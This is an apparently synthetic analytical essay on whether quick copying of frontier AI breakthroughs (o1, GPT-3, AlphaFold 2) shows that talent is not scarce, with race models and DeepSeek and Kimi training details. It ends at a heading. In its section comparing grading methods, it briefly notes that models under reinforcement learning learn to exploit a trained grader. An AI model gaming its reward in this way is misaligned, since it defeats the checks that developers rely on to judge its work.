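# Fast replication of frontier AI breakthroughs as evidence that key researchers are not scarce

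## The argument from fast replication

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, has followed close behind them. When one lab releases a breakthrough, meaning a method or result that gives it a clear gain in capability or efficiency, other labs often have something similar within months. Some observers conclude that no small group of researchers sets the pace of AI. They argue that ideas are plentiful and that the scarce input is compute, the computing power labs use to train models, run experiments and serve customers.

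### What goes into a model

Most frontier systems are language models, which labs train in two main stages. The first, pretraining, starts with a neural network, a very large formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software feeds the network a passage of text, and the network outputs a probability for every possible next word fragment. The software then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next fragment more likely. After trillions of predictions, the network can write fluent text and answer many questions. As the lab adds data, parameters and compute, the network's average error falls smoothly, following a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the avoidable part of the error by roughly the same proportion. Labs measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

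The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a math or programming problem, for example, and a grader scores the attempt. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the steps behind high scores more likely. The researcher Ilya Sutskever explained in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this stage can use so much compute because each attempt can be very long and produces only a little learning.

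Researchers propose changes to the network's design, the data or the grading, test them on small models, and judge which results will hold up in a large one. Engineers then make the chosen recipe run on thousands of chips at once. Every step uses compute, not only the final training run. Most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

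DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shows how the inputs combine. The method cuts the memory a model needs while processing text to between 5 and 13 percent of what the usual design takes. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the lab's founder, Liang Wenfeng, traced it to a young researcher who thought of designing an alternative after summarising how attention (the part of the network that relates words to one another) had evolved. DeepSeek then formed a team around the idea, which took months to get working. Anyone at the lab could use its chips without asking permission. It is hard to say whether the researcher's idea, the team's work or the free access to chips contributed most to the method.

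### Four executives on people, ideas and secrets

The opposing belief, that a small number of researchers set the pace, lay behind the enormous pay offers of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC on 8 August that year that the bidders hoped a few algorithmic ideas remained between current systems and superintelligence, and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could work them out (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). But Altman himself thought that OpenAI could probably find many thousands of capable people, and that tens or even hundreds of thousands existed worldwide. He said some companies had simply gone after "a few shiny names".

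Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that many of the labs train on, told a podcast panel that about 150 AI researchers "with enough funding behind them" could probably create an OpenAI, according to Burleigh (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he’s created more billionaires in his team*. He added that OpenAI and DeepMind had both been about that size. The remark gives the size of one team and not the number of such teams the world could staff, so it doesn't show that talent is scarce, although people sometimes quote it as evidence of that. If Altman's figures are also right, no particular group of 150 would matter much, because the 3,000 people at his low end could fill twenty labs of that size and the 100,000 at his high end could fill more than 600.

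Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to found Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that the world now had "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He blamed the success of scaling. Adding compute worked so reliably, he said, that everyone began to do the same thing. Labs pursuing the same programme will tend to reach its next step at about the same time, so replication would tend to be fast even if hardly anyone could open a new direction.

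Liang's view is the one most often cited against the idea of a lasting lead. In the 2024 interview, he said that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. But he also said that, although technology has no secrets, replication takes time and money, and a company that has to build a team from nothing faces a wide gap in practice. He said DeepSeek's own advantage was its staff, their accumulated know-how and a culture capable of innovation. He denied that the lab employed any wizards and said most of its staff were recent graduates or doctoral students near the end of their studies.

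Two years later Liang apparently went further, calling the shortage of AI talent a passing phase that training would resolve in two or three years and comparing it to earlier shortages of web developers and pilots. The remarks come from a leaked 2026 recording that he has not confirmed, extracts of which appear in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, adds that he repeatedly described DeepSeek's staff as "regular people" whose strength was teamwork.

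All four had something to gain from what they said. Altman was losing staff to Meta's offers and had reason to call researchers replaceable, while Huang profits when investors fund new labs. Sutskever's company had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals, so it suited him to say that ideas matter more than having the most computing power. Liang was explaining to investors why a lab of little-known graduates could compete. Their statements show the main positions, but none is based on measurement.

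### Who exactly is scarce

Discussions of researcher scarcity conflate three claims. The first is that a single person is indispensable, so a breakthrough would have come years later without them. The second is that a single lab's team is indispensable, although any one member could leave without much harm. Both are forms of key-person scarcity, the claim that removing particular researchers would cause a long counterfactual delay (the extra time the breakthrough would have taken without that person or team). The third is pool scarcity, the claim that progress depends on a small group of able researchers spread over several labs, none of them individually indispensable.

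Someone can accept one of these claims and not another, even about a single company. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates a summary of a closed meeting in China on 26 January 2025, where dozens of researchers, investors and other industry insiders discussed the company. The participants thought it unlikely that poaching one person would break the lab's advantage, but they also called Liang, its founder, its core person. They therefore doubted that any one recruit was indispensable, but left open the possibility that the founder or the team as a whole was.

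Fast replication does least to test pool scarcity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 200 people in the world can do frontier research and that five labs employ 40 each. If one of them retires, 39 colleagues carry on. If one lab shuts and its staff leave the field, the other four produce the same result a few months later. But if all 200 leave, progress stalls for years. Release dates alone would show fast replication in this world, and just as clearly in a world with 100,000 such people. Months-long gaps between labs are therefore consistent with both Altman's estimate and the "medium-sized handful" that the bidders had in mind.

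A researcher can determine which lab leads even if the field does not depend on them. Suppose lab A will reach a breakthrough in March if it keeps a certain researcher and in September if it does not, while lab B will reach it in May either way. Losing the researcher would delay lab A by six months and lose it first place, but would delay the field by only two months. Lab A might sensibly pay a fortune to keep the researcher, but that would show only that leads are valuable to labs.

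The same caution applies to compute. Epoch AI concluded that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubted that cleverer methods could make up for a tenfold disadvantage. But this finding is about how labs rank against each other. Even if a lab with ten times its rivals' compute led every year, the speed of the whole field could still depend on how often anyone had a good idea.

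### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the case against key-person scarcity runs as follows.

1. Breakthroughs reappear at other labs within months. The evidence here is the replication lag, the time from a breakthrough's first public release to its replication at a second lab.
2. The later labs reached them independently, which means without the first lab's people, documents, model outputs or demonstration that the thing works. What bears on this is the record of what the later teams knew, whom they had hired and when they began.
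3. So the first team's absence would have cost little time. The most direct evidence comes from cases in which researchers died or left, and from multiples, discoveries that two or more people or teams made without each other's help.
4. What then limits progress is compute, not ideas or people. This turns on how results change when labs get more compute or more researchers while the other input stays fixed.

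Step 1 is well supported, at least in outline. Epoch AI notes that several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. It also notes that, outside language models, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and from limited public information. However, the phrase "something similar" is ambiguous, because a second lab may have obtained the same method or the same capability, perhaps by another route. Matching scores show that the lab has the same capability, but not that it used the same method.

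The argument depends most on step 2, which is also its weakest step. Once a lab releases a model that shows an approach works, its rivals know the approach is worth pursuing and can move people and chips onto it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, and notes that information also spreads through gossip, researchers who change employers, and reconstruction from public documents. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, which is called distillation. The participants at the January 2025 meeting estimated that a follower needs about a tenth of a pioneer's compute, partly because it can aim from the first day at an end point that somebody else has already reached. The estimate is rough, but if it is even nearly right, a short lag is good evidence that following is easy but little evidence of how soon the followers would have succeeded alone.

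If step 2 fails, it does not follow that key researchers are scarce. A lab that copied a method in four months might have found it unaided in six months or in six years, and the lag does not show which. Quick copying still shows that several labs have the skill to carry out a known idea, which counts against the view that only one team can do the engineering. It does not test the skill of picking the idea in the first place, which the bidders of 2025 hoped to buy.

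If the teams worked independently, step 3 follows for the lab that came first. If a second team was four months behind, the first team's absence would have delayed the breakthrough by about four months. But step 3 considers the removal of only one team at a time. It doesn't show what would happen if every team that was close were removed, so the argument doesn't rule out pool scarcity.

Step 4 does not follow from the other three. It works by elimination, but people and compute are not the only things that could be scarce. Good ideas could be scarce even if there are plenty of people to look for them. In the leaked transcript, Liang likens exploratory research to a lucky dip. He says that anyone can try it and that it needs very few chips, but he could not say whether talent or something else determines who finds what. If that is accurate, good ideas are rare even though no individual is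 indispensable. The pace of exploratory research would then depend on how many people are trying, and money for chips would do little to speed it up.

Sutskever told Patel that proving a new idea need not take the largest computer. He said that no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips from 2017. But he allowed that compute becomes one of the big differentiators among labs that share a paradigm. He also agreed with Patel's objection that the transformer became the standard only as people validated it with more and more compute. Compute may therefore limit how quickly the field recognises a good idea, even when it does not limit how quickly someone comes up with it.

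The labs' budgets show how much they value compute, but not why they value it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on its filing for a stock-market listing. Some of that compute will serve customers, which doesn't bear directly on research. Mowshowitz also describes the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. To the extent that this plan succeeds, a lab will be able to buy research labour by buying compute, which will make it harder to separate compute from ideas and people as step 4 does.

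## What the time between a breakthrough and its copy measures

Suppose lab A makes a breakthrough. Lab A's counterfactual delay is how much later some other lab would have made the same breakthrough if lab A had never existed. Nobody can observe this, so people use the replication lag instead. The two are equal if lab A released its result at once, the second lab obtained the same result, and the second lab would have finished on the same day without the release.

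Even then, the lag is normally only an upper limit on how long losing one researcher would have delayed the breakthrough, because colleagues might have finished the work anyway. The delay could be longer than the lag if rivals were also using that researcher's earlier work.

### A race between equal labs

Economists have a standard model of such races. In the version by Loury (1979), identical firms pay for research, chance decides when each one finishes, and the earliest finisher takes the prize. The finishing times follow an exponential distribution. This means that a firm that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding next month however long it has been trying. (Historians of science use a related model, the Poisson, to work out how often multiples should occur.)

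Call each lab's rate of success λ, so that a lab working alone needs 1/λ months on average. When several labs work separately, their rates add up, so n labs together succeed at a rate of nλ. Then:

- the first success comes after 1/(nλ) months on average;
- the next comes a further 1/((n−1)λ) months later, if the remaining labs learn nothing from the winner.

That second interval is also the counterfactual delay. Without the winner, the other labs would have finished when they did anyway, so the runner-up would have made the discovery first.

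Suppose five labs would each need 60 months on average to make a discovery alone. The first succeeds after an average of 12 months (60 divided by 5), and the next 15 months later (60 divided by 4). If the winner's release makes the other four labs five times faster, because they now know what to build, each would need only 12 months alone, and the first of them would finish after an average of 3. An observer who sees that 3-month lag may conclude that the winner brought the discovery forward by 3 months. The winner actually brought it forward by 15, because without the winner there would have been no release to speed up the others.

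If a release makes the other labs k times faster, the lag before they copy the breakthrough is the time they would have taken without the release, divided by k. A lag of 3 months could therefore mean a counterfactual delay of 3 months (if k is 1), 15 months (if k is 5) or 5 years (if k is 20).

The gap also varies by chance. Even if the labs learned nothing from one another, the gap in this example would be under 3 months about 18 percent of the time and over 30 months about 14 percent of the time. So one quick replication is weak evidence of a short average delay, even when the second lab was clearly independent.

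Halving every lab's rate from the start, as might happen if able researchers were scarcer everywhere, would raise the average wait for the first success from 12 months to 24. Still, no single lab would be indispensable. Closing one of the five before the race began would raise the wait only to 30 months, because a lab chosen in advance would have won only one time in five. With the same fivefold boost from the release, the observed lag would rise from 3 months to 6, which most people would still call fast. If copying takes only ordinary engineering skill, and that skill is no scarcer than before, the lag may not change at all. So pool scarcity could halve the speed of the whole field and be hard to detect from the release dates.

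### Unequal labs and changing odds

Real labs are not equal. Suppose that, on average, one lab would need 15 months alone and four others would need 240 months each. The first success still comes after an average of 12 months, as in the equal race. But the fast lab wins 80 percent of the time, and when it does, the first of the other four to succeed would have taken another 60 months on average without its help. If the fast lab's release made the others twenty times faster, the average lag would again be 3 months. A first success after a year and a copy three months later are therefore consistent with both a field of interchangeable labs and one that depends heavily on a single lab.

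The assumption of constant rates is also doubtful. Doraszelski (2003) pointed out that in these models the knowledge a firm has gained from past research does not affect its current efforts. In practice, labs build on what they have learned. If a project takes each lab about a year of steady work and they all begin together, they will finish within weeks of one another even without copying. Labs that are all waiting for the same advance, such as a faster chip or a technique that somebody else publishes, will also finish close together, because their chances of success are close to zero before it arrives and high afterwards.

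Both possibilities favour the argument from fast replication, because either would make both the true delay and the lag short. However, they apply only to labs already working on the problem. A lab that was not trying had a rate near zero, and the rival's release may be the reason it started.

### Knowing that it works

On 27 December 2024 Altman wrote on X that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works." EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* took this as an apparent dig at DeepSeek and other competitors. International Intrigue's *Did China just dethrone OpenAI?* quotes more of the post, in which he added that it is extremely hard to do something new and risky when you don't know whether it will work. It suited OpenAI to play down its imitators, but the remark is compatible with his later estimate that thousands of people could do this research.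 The hard part, in his account, is betting on an unproven idea, and a lab with plenty of able people may still not do that.

A rival's release shows that the problem can be solved, which removes much of that risk even if it reveals nothing about the method. Early in the Cold War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy* that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He thought the one secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible. Once that was known, he expected scientists anywhere in the world to need only a few years to build one more or less independently, because the ability and the laboratories were so widespread.

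AlphaFold 2 is the best-documented case of this kind in AI. DeepMind described the system in a brief presentation on 1 December 2020 at CASP14, that year's round of a biennial blind test of protein-structure prediction. The company promised a paper and software but revealed little else, according to a news report on Portside. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had ranked second in the test, then set out to build a comparable system.

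The group knew something about how DeepMind's system worked, as well as that it worked. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five design ideas from DeepMind's presentation. One was to give the network the aligned sequences of related proteins directly, instead of statistics computed from them. Another was to train the whole system in one piece, from the amino-acid sequence to the final three-dimensional coordinates. But Epoch AI notes that the group did not know the detailed architecture, the training tricks or the formulas DeepMind used to score errors during training.

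Baek and colleagues therefore tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. They first built a network with two tracks, as AlphaFold 2 had, one for the sequence and one for the distances between pairs of amino acids. It did considerably better than their earlier system. They then added a third track that worked on the three-dimensional coordinates at the same time, and this version, RoseTTAFold, did better still. By 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the presentation, it was running in a continuous public test, where it beat every other server over the next five weeks. DeepMind did not publish its methods until 15 July, the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

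RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's capability with a different method. On the CASP14 proteins, it scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of structural similarity, compared with about 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's reading of the published chart. Baek and colleagues thought hardware limits might explain part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that they still used about half of AlphaFold 2's training compute, training the network on 64 chips for four weeks.

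So at least one team besides DeepMind had the skill to build such a system, and a university could find enough compute. But the work was not independent. GeekWire quotes Baker as saying, "Our work is really based on their advances." Nobody knows how long his group would have taken without the presentation. The group was the strongest of DeepMind's competitors, but it had still been far behind in the test.

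In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier judged that DeepMind and Google's AI labs already had the engineers, data and compute to build a language model like GPT-3 when OpenAI published it in May 2020. In his view, they hadn't built one because they didn't realise how useful it would be or how predictably scaling would pay off. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

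DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier's best guess, in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. Without that knowledge, Gopher might have taken about 13 months, which makes k roughly 2, close to Wiener's fifty percent. Cottier also estimated, mainly from trends in training compute, that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. Elsewhere he estimated that if OpenAI had not published, another lab would have taken only six months to find either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. These are one analyst's rough judgements, and they don't quite agree. If they are even roughly right, the seven-month lag was a fair guide to how long OpenAI's absence would have delayed the field, which was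 about a year at most.

Evidence from older industries suggests that copying is often slower than Altman's remark implies. The economist Edwin Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, summarised data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitators spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long, so k was only about 1.4. But for about half the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent or more than 100 percent of the innovator's time. Copying cost at least as much as inventing for about a seventh of the products, often because the innovator had know-how that was not in its patents. Because these figures include building plants and starting production, which AI labs don't have to do in the same way, they may understate how much a release helps a rival lab.

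### Errors in the dates

Release dates are poor records of when labs discovered things. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 by October 2019, seven months before the paper. A senior member of OpenAI told another researcher, in an interview that Cottier quotes, "We delayed the paper." DeepMind then kept Gopher back for a year, from December 2020 to December 2021. The same pair of models therefore gives three different gaps:

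- 7 months from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training, which is the replication lag;
- 14 months from the end of one training run to the end of the other;
- 19 months from one publication to the other.

Hopenhayn and Squintani modeled a patent race with this kind of secrecy. Rivals can't see a firm's breakthrough, and its value keeps growing for a time afterwards, so the firm has a reason to wait before disclosing it. AI labs have other reasons to wait, such as safety testing, and OpenAI had probably finished its reasoning model o1 some time before announcing it. If a lab makes a discovery in month 12 and releases it in month 18, and a rival makes the same discovery unaided in month 27, the lag from release is 9 months but the delay from discovery is 15. A follower that holds back its own result has the opposite effect, making the lag look longer than it was.

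Failed copies cause a different error. Labs rarely announce them, so a list of successful copies makes replication look faster and easier than it is. A company that spent a year failing to copy a rival would have little reason to mention it. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, is an exception because it worked in the open. It set out to replicate GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and got as far as a model with 20 billion. Mansfield partly avoided this problem by including products that had no imitator yet, which were 14 of his 48, and using the innovating firms' own estimates of what imitation would take.

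Some near-discoveries also go unrecorded. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a discovery probably made little difference if someone else would have made it shortly afterwards. But a commenter suggested that even Shannon and Einstein may have had close competitors who went unnoticed because the news spread so quickly. A lab that was two months from a result may adopt the published version and never report its own. In that case the true delay was short, but there is no second discovery to show it.

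Finally, the lag depends on whether an observer counts matching scores or matching methods, since models can reach equal scores by different methods. Rethink Priorities counted a model as a replication of GPT-3 only if it had the identical architecture and scored within 2 percent on the same benchmarks. By that standard, the first replication was Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. If only capability counts, the first was Gopher, 7 months after the paper.

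Cottier estimates that Meta's project to copy GPT-3 took 78 days up to the end of training. For most of the 23-month lag, Meta had not yet begun, and better chips and public software were making the job cheaper. Cottier put the cost of the final training run at about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3. A long lag can therefore mean that there was little interest in copying the breakthrough, or that waiting saved money.

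### Four explanations and their predictions

A lab may copy a breakthrough quickly because ideas are abundant, because information spreads, because researchers move between labs, or because it has enough compute. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same breakthrough. To replicate GPT-3, DeepMind and Google needed the insight, but Rethink Priorities found that the main obstacle for developers in general was compute, followed by expertise.

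The explanations predict different starting times for the second lab and different labs that should be quick. They also affect how well the lag estimates the counterfactual delay. The lag is a fair estimate if ideas are abundant, but not if information or people moved from the first lab to the second. If compute is the limiting factor, the lag mostly shows which labs had enough compute to follow, and the counterfactual delay depends on whether any of them would have tried the idea on their own.

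| Explanation | When the second lab starts | Where lags should be short | Where lags should be long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant ideas | Before the first lab's release | Between labs working on the same problem, even if each keeps its work secret | On problems that few labs are working on |
| Spreading information | After a release, a publication or a leak | Where the leader reveals its methods or lets rivals use its model | Where the leader hides even the fact that it has succeeded |
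| Moving people | After someone from the first team joins | At labs that hired from the first team, even if it published nothing | At labs that hired nobody from it, even if they have plenty of chips |
| Compute | Once it has enough chips | At labs with about as much compute as the leader | At labs with much less, even after the method is public, until chips become cheaper |

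## Reasoning models after OpenAI's o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Within six months at least seven other companies had released models that do the same. Two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models), also published how they trained theirs. Readers can use their papers to compare the methods and, to some extent, to work out what the labs already had before o1 appeared.

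### How labs train a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes far more about a problem than an ordinary language model does. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared the two kinds on math competition problems from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens (word fragments) per problem and solved about 25 percent. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, averaged 8,793 tokens and solved about 62 percent. A reasoning model uses much of the extra text to check its steps, abandon approaches that fail and try others. Asking an ordinary model the same question many times helps much less. On the AIME, a competition for American high-school students, taking the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers raised its accuracy only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent.

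Labs train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and software checks only the final result, not the reasoning, by comparing a number with the known answer or running a program against test cases. The model learns to check its steps more often because solutions that include checks are more often right.

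DeepSeek calls its version of this group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem and computes a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. The software makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

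Two safeguards keep each update small. Once an answer has become more or less probable by a set ratio, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training score. A penalty also grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a variant that discards such groups of answers. So the method works only on a model that already solves some of the problems some of the time. DeepSeek found this out early in the project, when it tried two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As the answers grew longer, they became repetitive, and the models' AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The method began to work when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters. A lab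 that wanted to copy o1 this way therefore needed a strong pretrained model first.

The specific algorithm, GRPO, mattered less. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model of about the same size to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO saves memory and compute by using the average score for a group of answers instead. But when DeepSeek compared the two on a set of math problems, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO after the researchers tuned one of PPO's settings.

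DeepSeek first applied GRPO to its pretrained model without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, up from 15.6 percent at the start of training.

### The releases that followed

*Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, an essay on the history of the method, lists the main releases by month. The table below gives the month for four of them and shows each lag as a range, calculated from the first and last days of that month.

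| Model | Lab | Released | Days after o1-preview | Kind of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | Preview, level with o1-preview on two math tests |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | 50–79 | Preview, well below o1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | 80–110 | Experimental version |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | Full match to o1 on math |
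| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 | Full match to o1 on math |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 142–169 | Main model, with its reasoning visible |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 142–169 | Main model, with reasoning that users can switch on |

The replication lag depends on which models one compares. DeepSeek (2024) announced that its preview matched o1-preview on the AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems, which gives a lag of 69 days between the two previews. R1 itself arrived 61 days later. DeepSeek tested it against a version of o1 dated 17 December, only 34 days before R1's release. But the better figure for the full model is 130 days, counted from 12 September, because OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1's results that day and rivals then knew what the method could do.

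Alibaba's preview fell well short of o1, which is why previews should be counted separately from full matches. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot's paper on its own model, reports that the preview scored 50 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 74.4 percent for o1, and ranked in the 62nd percentile on the programming site Codeforces, compared with the 94th for o1. The gap may have been due to the model's size rather than a worse method. When DeepSeek later used its own reinforcement learning on an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, the resulting model scored 47 percent on the AIME.

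R1 and Kimi k1.5 roughly matched o1 in math. On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored 79.8 percent and k1.5 scored 77.5. Both labs reported beating o1, but DeepSeek put o1's score at 79.2 and Moonshot put it at 74.4. Since these two figures differ by more than either lab's margin over o1, the scores show only that the models were about equal. The 2025 AIME is a cleaner test because its problems came out after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75 percent of them and o1 solved 80 percent.

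Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are weaker evidence that labs could find the method for themselves, because DeepSeek had already published how it trained R1, along with the model's parameters. But both came out within 39 days of R1, which left little time to start from nothing, so xAI and Anthropic had probably begun earlier, with o1 as their example.

### Two recipes published on the same day

DeepSeek and Moonshot released their models on the same day, so neither lab could have copied its recipe from the other's paper. The table lists the main steps side by side.

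| Step | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples before reinforcement learning | A few thousand, based on R1-Zero's own solutions | A small set, written by a model and checked for correct answers |
| Checking math answers | Fixed rules compare the answer with the reference | A trained model compares the answer with the reference |
| Checking programs | Test cases | Test cases |
| Scoring an answer against its group | Subtract the mean, then divide by the standard deviation | Subtract the mean |
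| Length of the reasoning | Up to 32,768 tokens | Up to about 128,000 tokens, with a penalty for long answers |
| Problems | Text only, including multiple-choice science questions | Text and images, without multiple-choice questions |
| Afterwards | Further training for general use | Methods for getting similar results from shorter answers |

The two labs made the same central choices. They rewarded the final result and did not use tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a solution and pursues the most promising. They also did not use the kind of predictor that PPO needs or a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning.

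The two labs even solved one practical problem in nearly the same way. Programming-contest sites rarely publish the test cases they use to judge entries, so both labs had a language model write code to generate tests. They then ran programs known to be correct on those tests and threw out the tests that gave inconsistent or wrong results.

The differences are mostly in the details of the algorithm. Moonshot used a variant of mirror descent. When two of eight answers are correct, it scores each correct answer +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The ratio is three to one, as in GRPO, so within a single problem the two methods push the model in the same direction. They differ in how much each problem counts. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Moonshot gave difficult problems more weight by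 choosing them more often.

The labs also checked math answers differently. Moonshot trained a model to judge whether two answers matched, because a correct answer can take several forms, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2). In manual spot checks, a version that wrote out its reasoning before deciding was right 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 84.4 percent for one that did not. DeepSeek preferred fixed rules for math because it had found that models under training learn to exploit a trained grader. Moonshot worried about models guessing, so it removed any problem that a model could guess correctly within eight attempts. It left out multiple-choice questions for a similar reason, while DeepSeek trained on 22,000 of them.

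Moonshot said it left out search because a model can do the same work in text. A search program records the steps it has tried and how promising each one looked. A model with enough room to write can keep that record in a single long answer, where it can try a step, find it wrong and go back. Moonshot said it left out the predictor because it would penalise a wrong step immediately, and Moonshot wanted the model to learn from making a mistake and recovering. It therefore rewarded any solution that ended correctly, even if some steps along the way were wrong.

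This agreement between the labs suggests that the recipe wasn't hard to find for a capable team that knew roughly what to look for. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), a newsletter article written the day after the two releases, judged that the problems and their rewards mattered most and that many smaller details were interchangeable. However, both labs had seen o1, and Moonshot could also study the reasoning of DeepSeek's preview model, which had been visible to any user for two months.

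DeepSeek's paper also credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewards for final answers alone produce long reasoning, and Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and the rule-based math rewards. All three are among 18 core contributors. Losing Wang and Guo might have set DeepSeek back considerably, but it would hardly have delayed the field, because Moonshot had a comparable model on the same day. This does not rule out a shortage in the overall pool of such researchers, though.

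### What the labs could read before o1

Researchers had published most of the ingredients by the summer of 2024. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a model solves more problems if its prompt includes a few examples worked out step by step. Two months later, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on reasoning it had written itself. The procedure was a loop:

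1. The model writes out reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set.
2. Where the answer is wrong, the model sees the correct one and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
3. The researchers train the original model on all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer.
4. The improved model starts again from the first step.

Using a model with 6 billion parameters, Zelikman and colleagues scored 72.5 percent on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 73.0 percent for a model 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly. They noted that the loop approximately maximises the expected number of correct answers, which makes it a rough form of reinforcement learning, and suggested that others look into the connection. R1-Zero's main reward is also for correct answers. The biggest mathematical difference is that STaR discards wrong answers, while GRPO also uses them,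 by making them less likely.

Other researchers thought a model would learn more from marks for each step. A DeepMind team compared rewards for steps with rewards for final answers in November 2022. In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, along with a set of 800,000 marked steps. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* says the paper is widely seen as o1's technical predecessor. If so, OpenAI's best-known publication on the subject pointed its rivals towards a technique that DeepSeek and Moonshot both ended up doing without.

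DeepSeek itself introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each question, and a trained reward model scored them. The researchers tried scoring both whole answers and separate steps. Accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent, a useful gain but much smaller than R1-Zero's. R1-Zero used the same algorithm, but almost everything else was different. The DeepSeekMath model was far smaller, its rewards came from a trained model, and its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, a thirty-second of R1-Zero's limit at the start of training. That left the model little room to learn to go back and correct itself.

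The last ingredient came in August 2024, when researchers from UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind found that using more compute while answering could let a model beat one with 14 times as many parameters. By the time o1-preview came out, any lab could have read how to run GRPO, and that models improve when they train on their own correct reasoning and when they work longer on a problem. But *Kimi k1.5* notes that no published work on reinforcement learning for language models had yet produced competitive results. The literature lacked a demonstration that rewarding only final answers, on a large model with room for very long reasoning, would work so well. Trying this without such a demonstration was the kind of bet Altman had in mind when he contrasted copying something that works with trying something risky.

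### The detour through search

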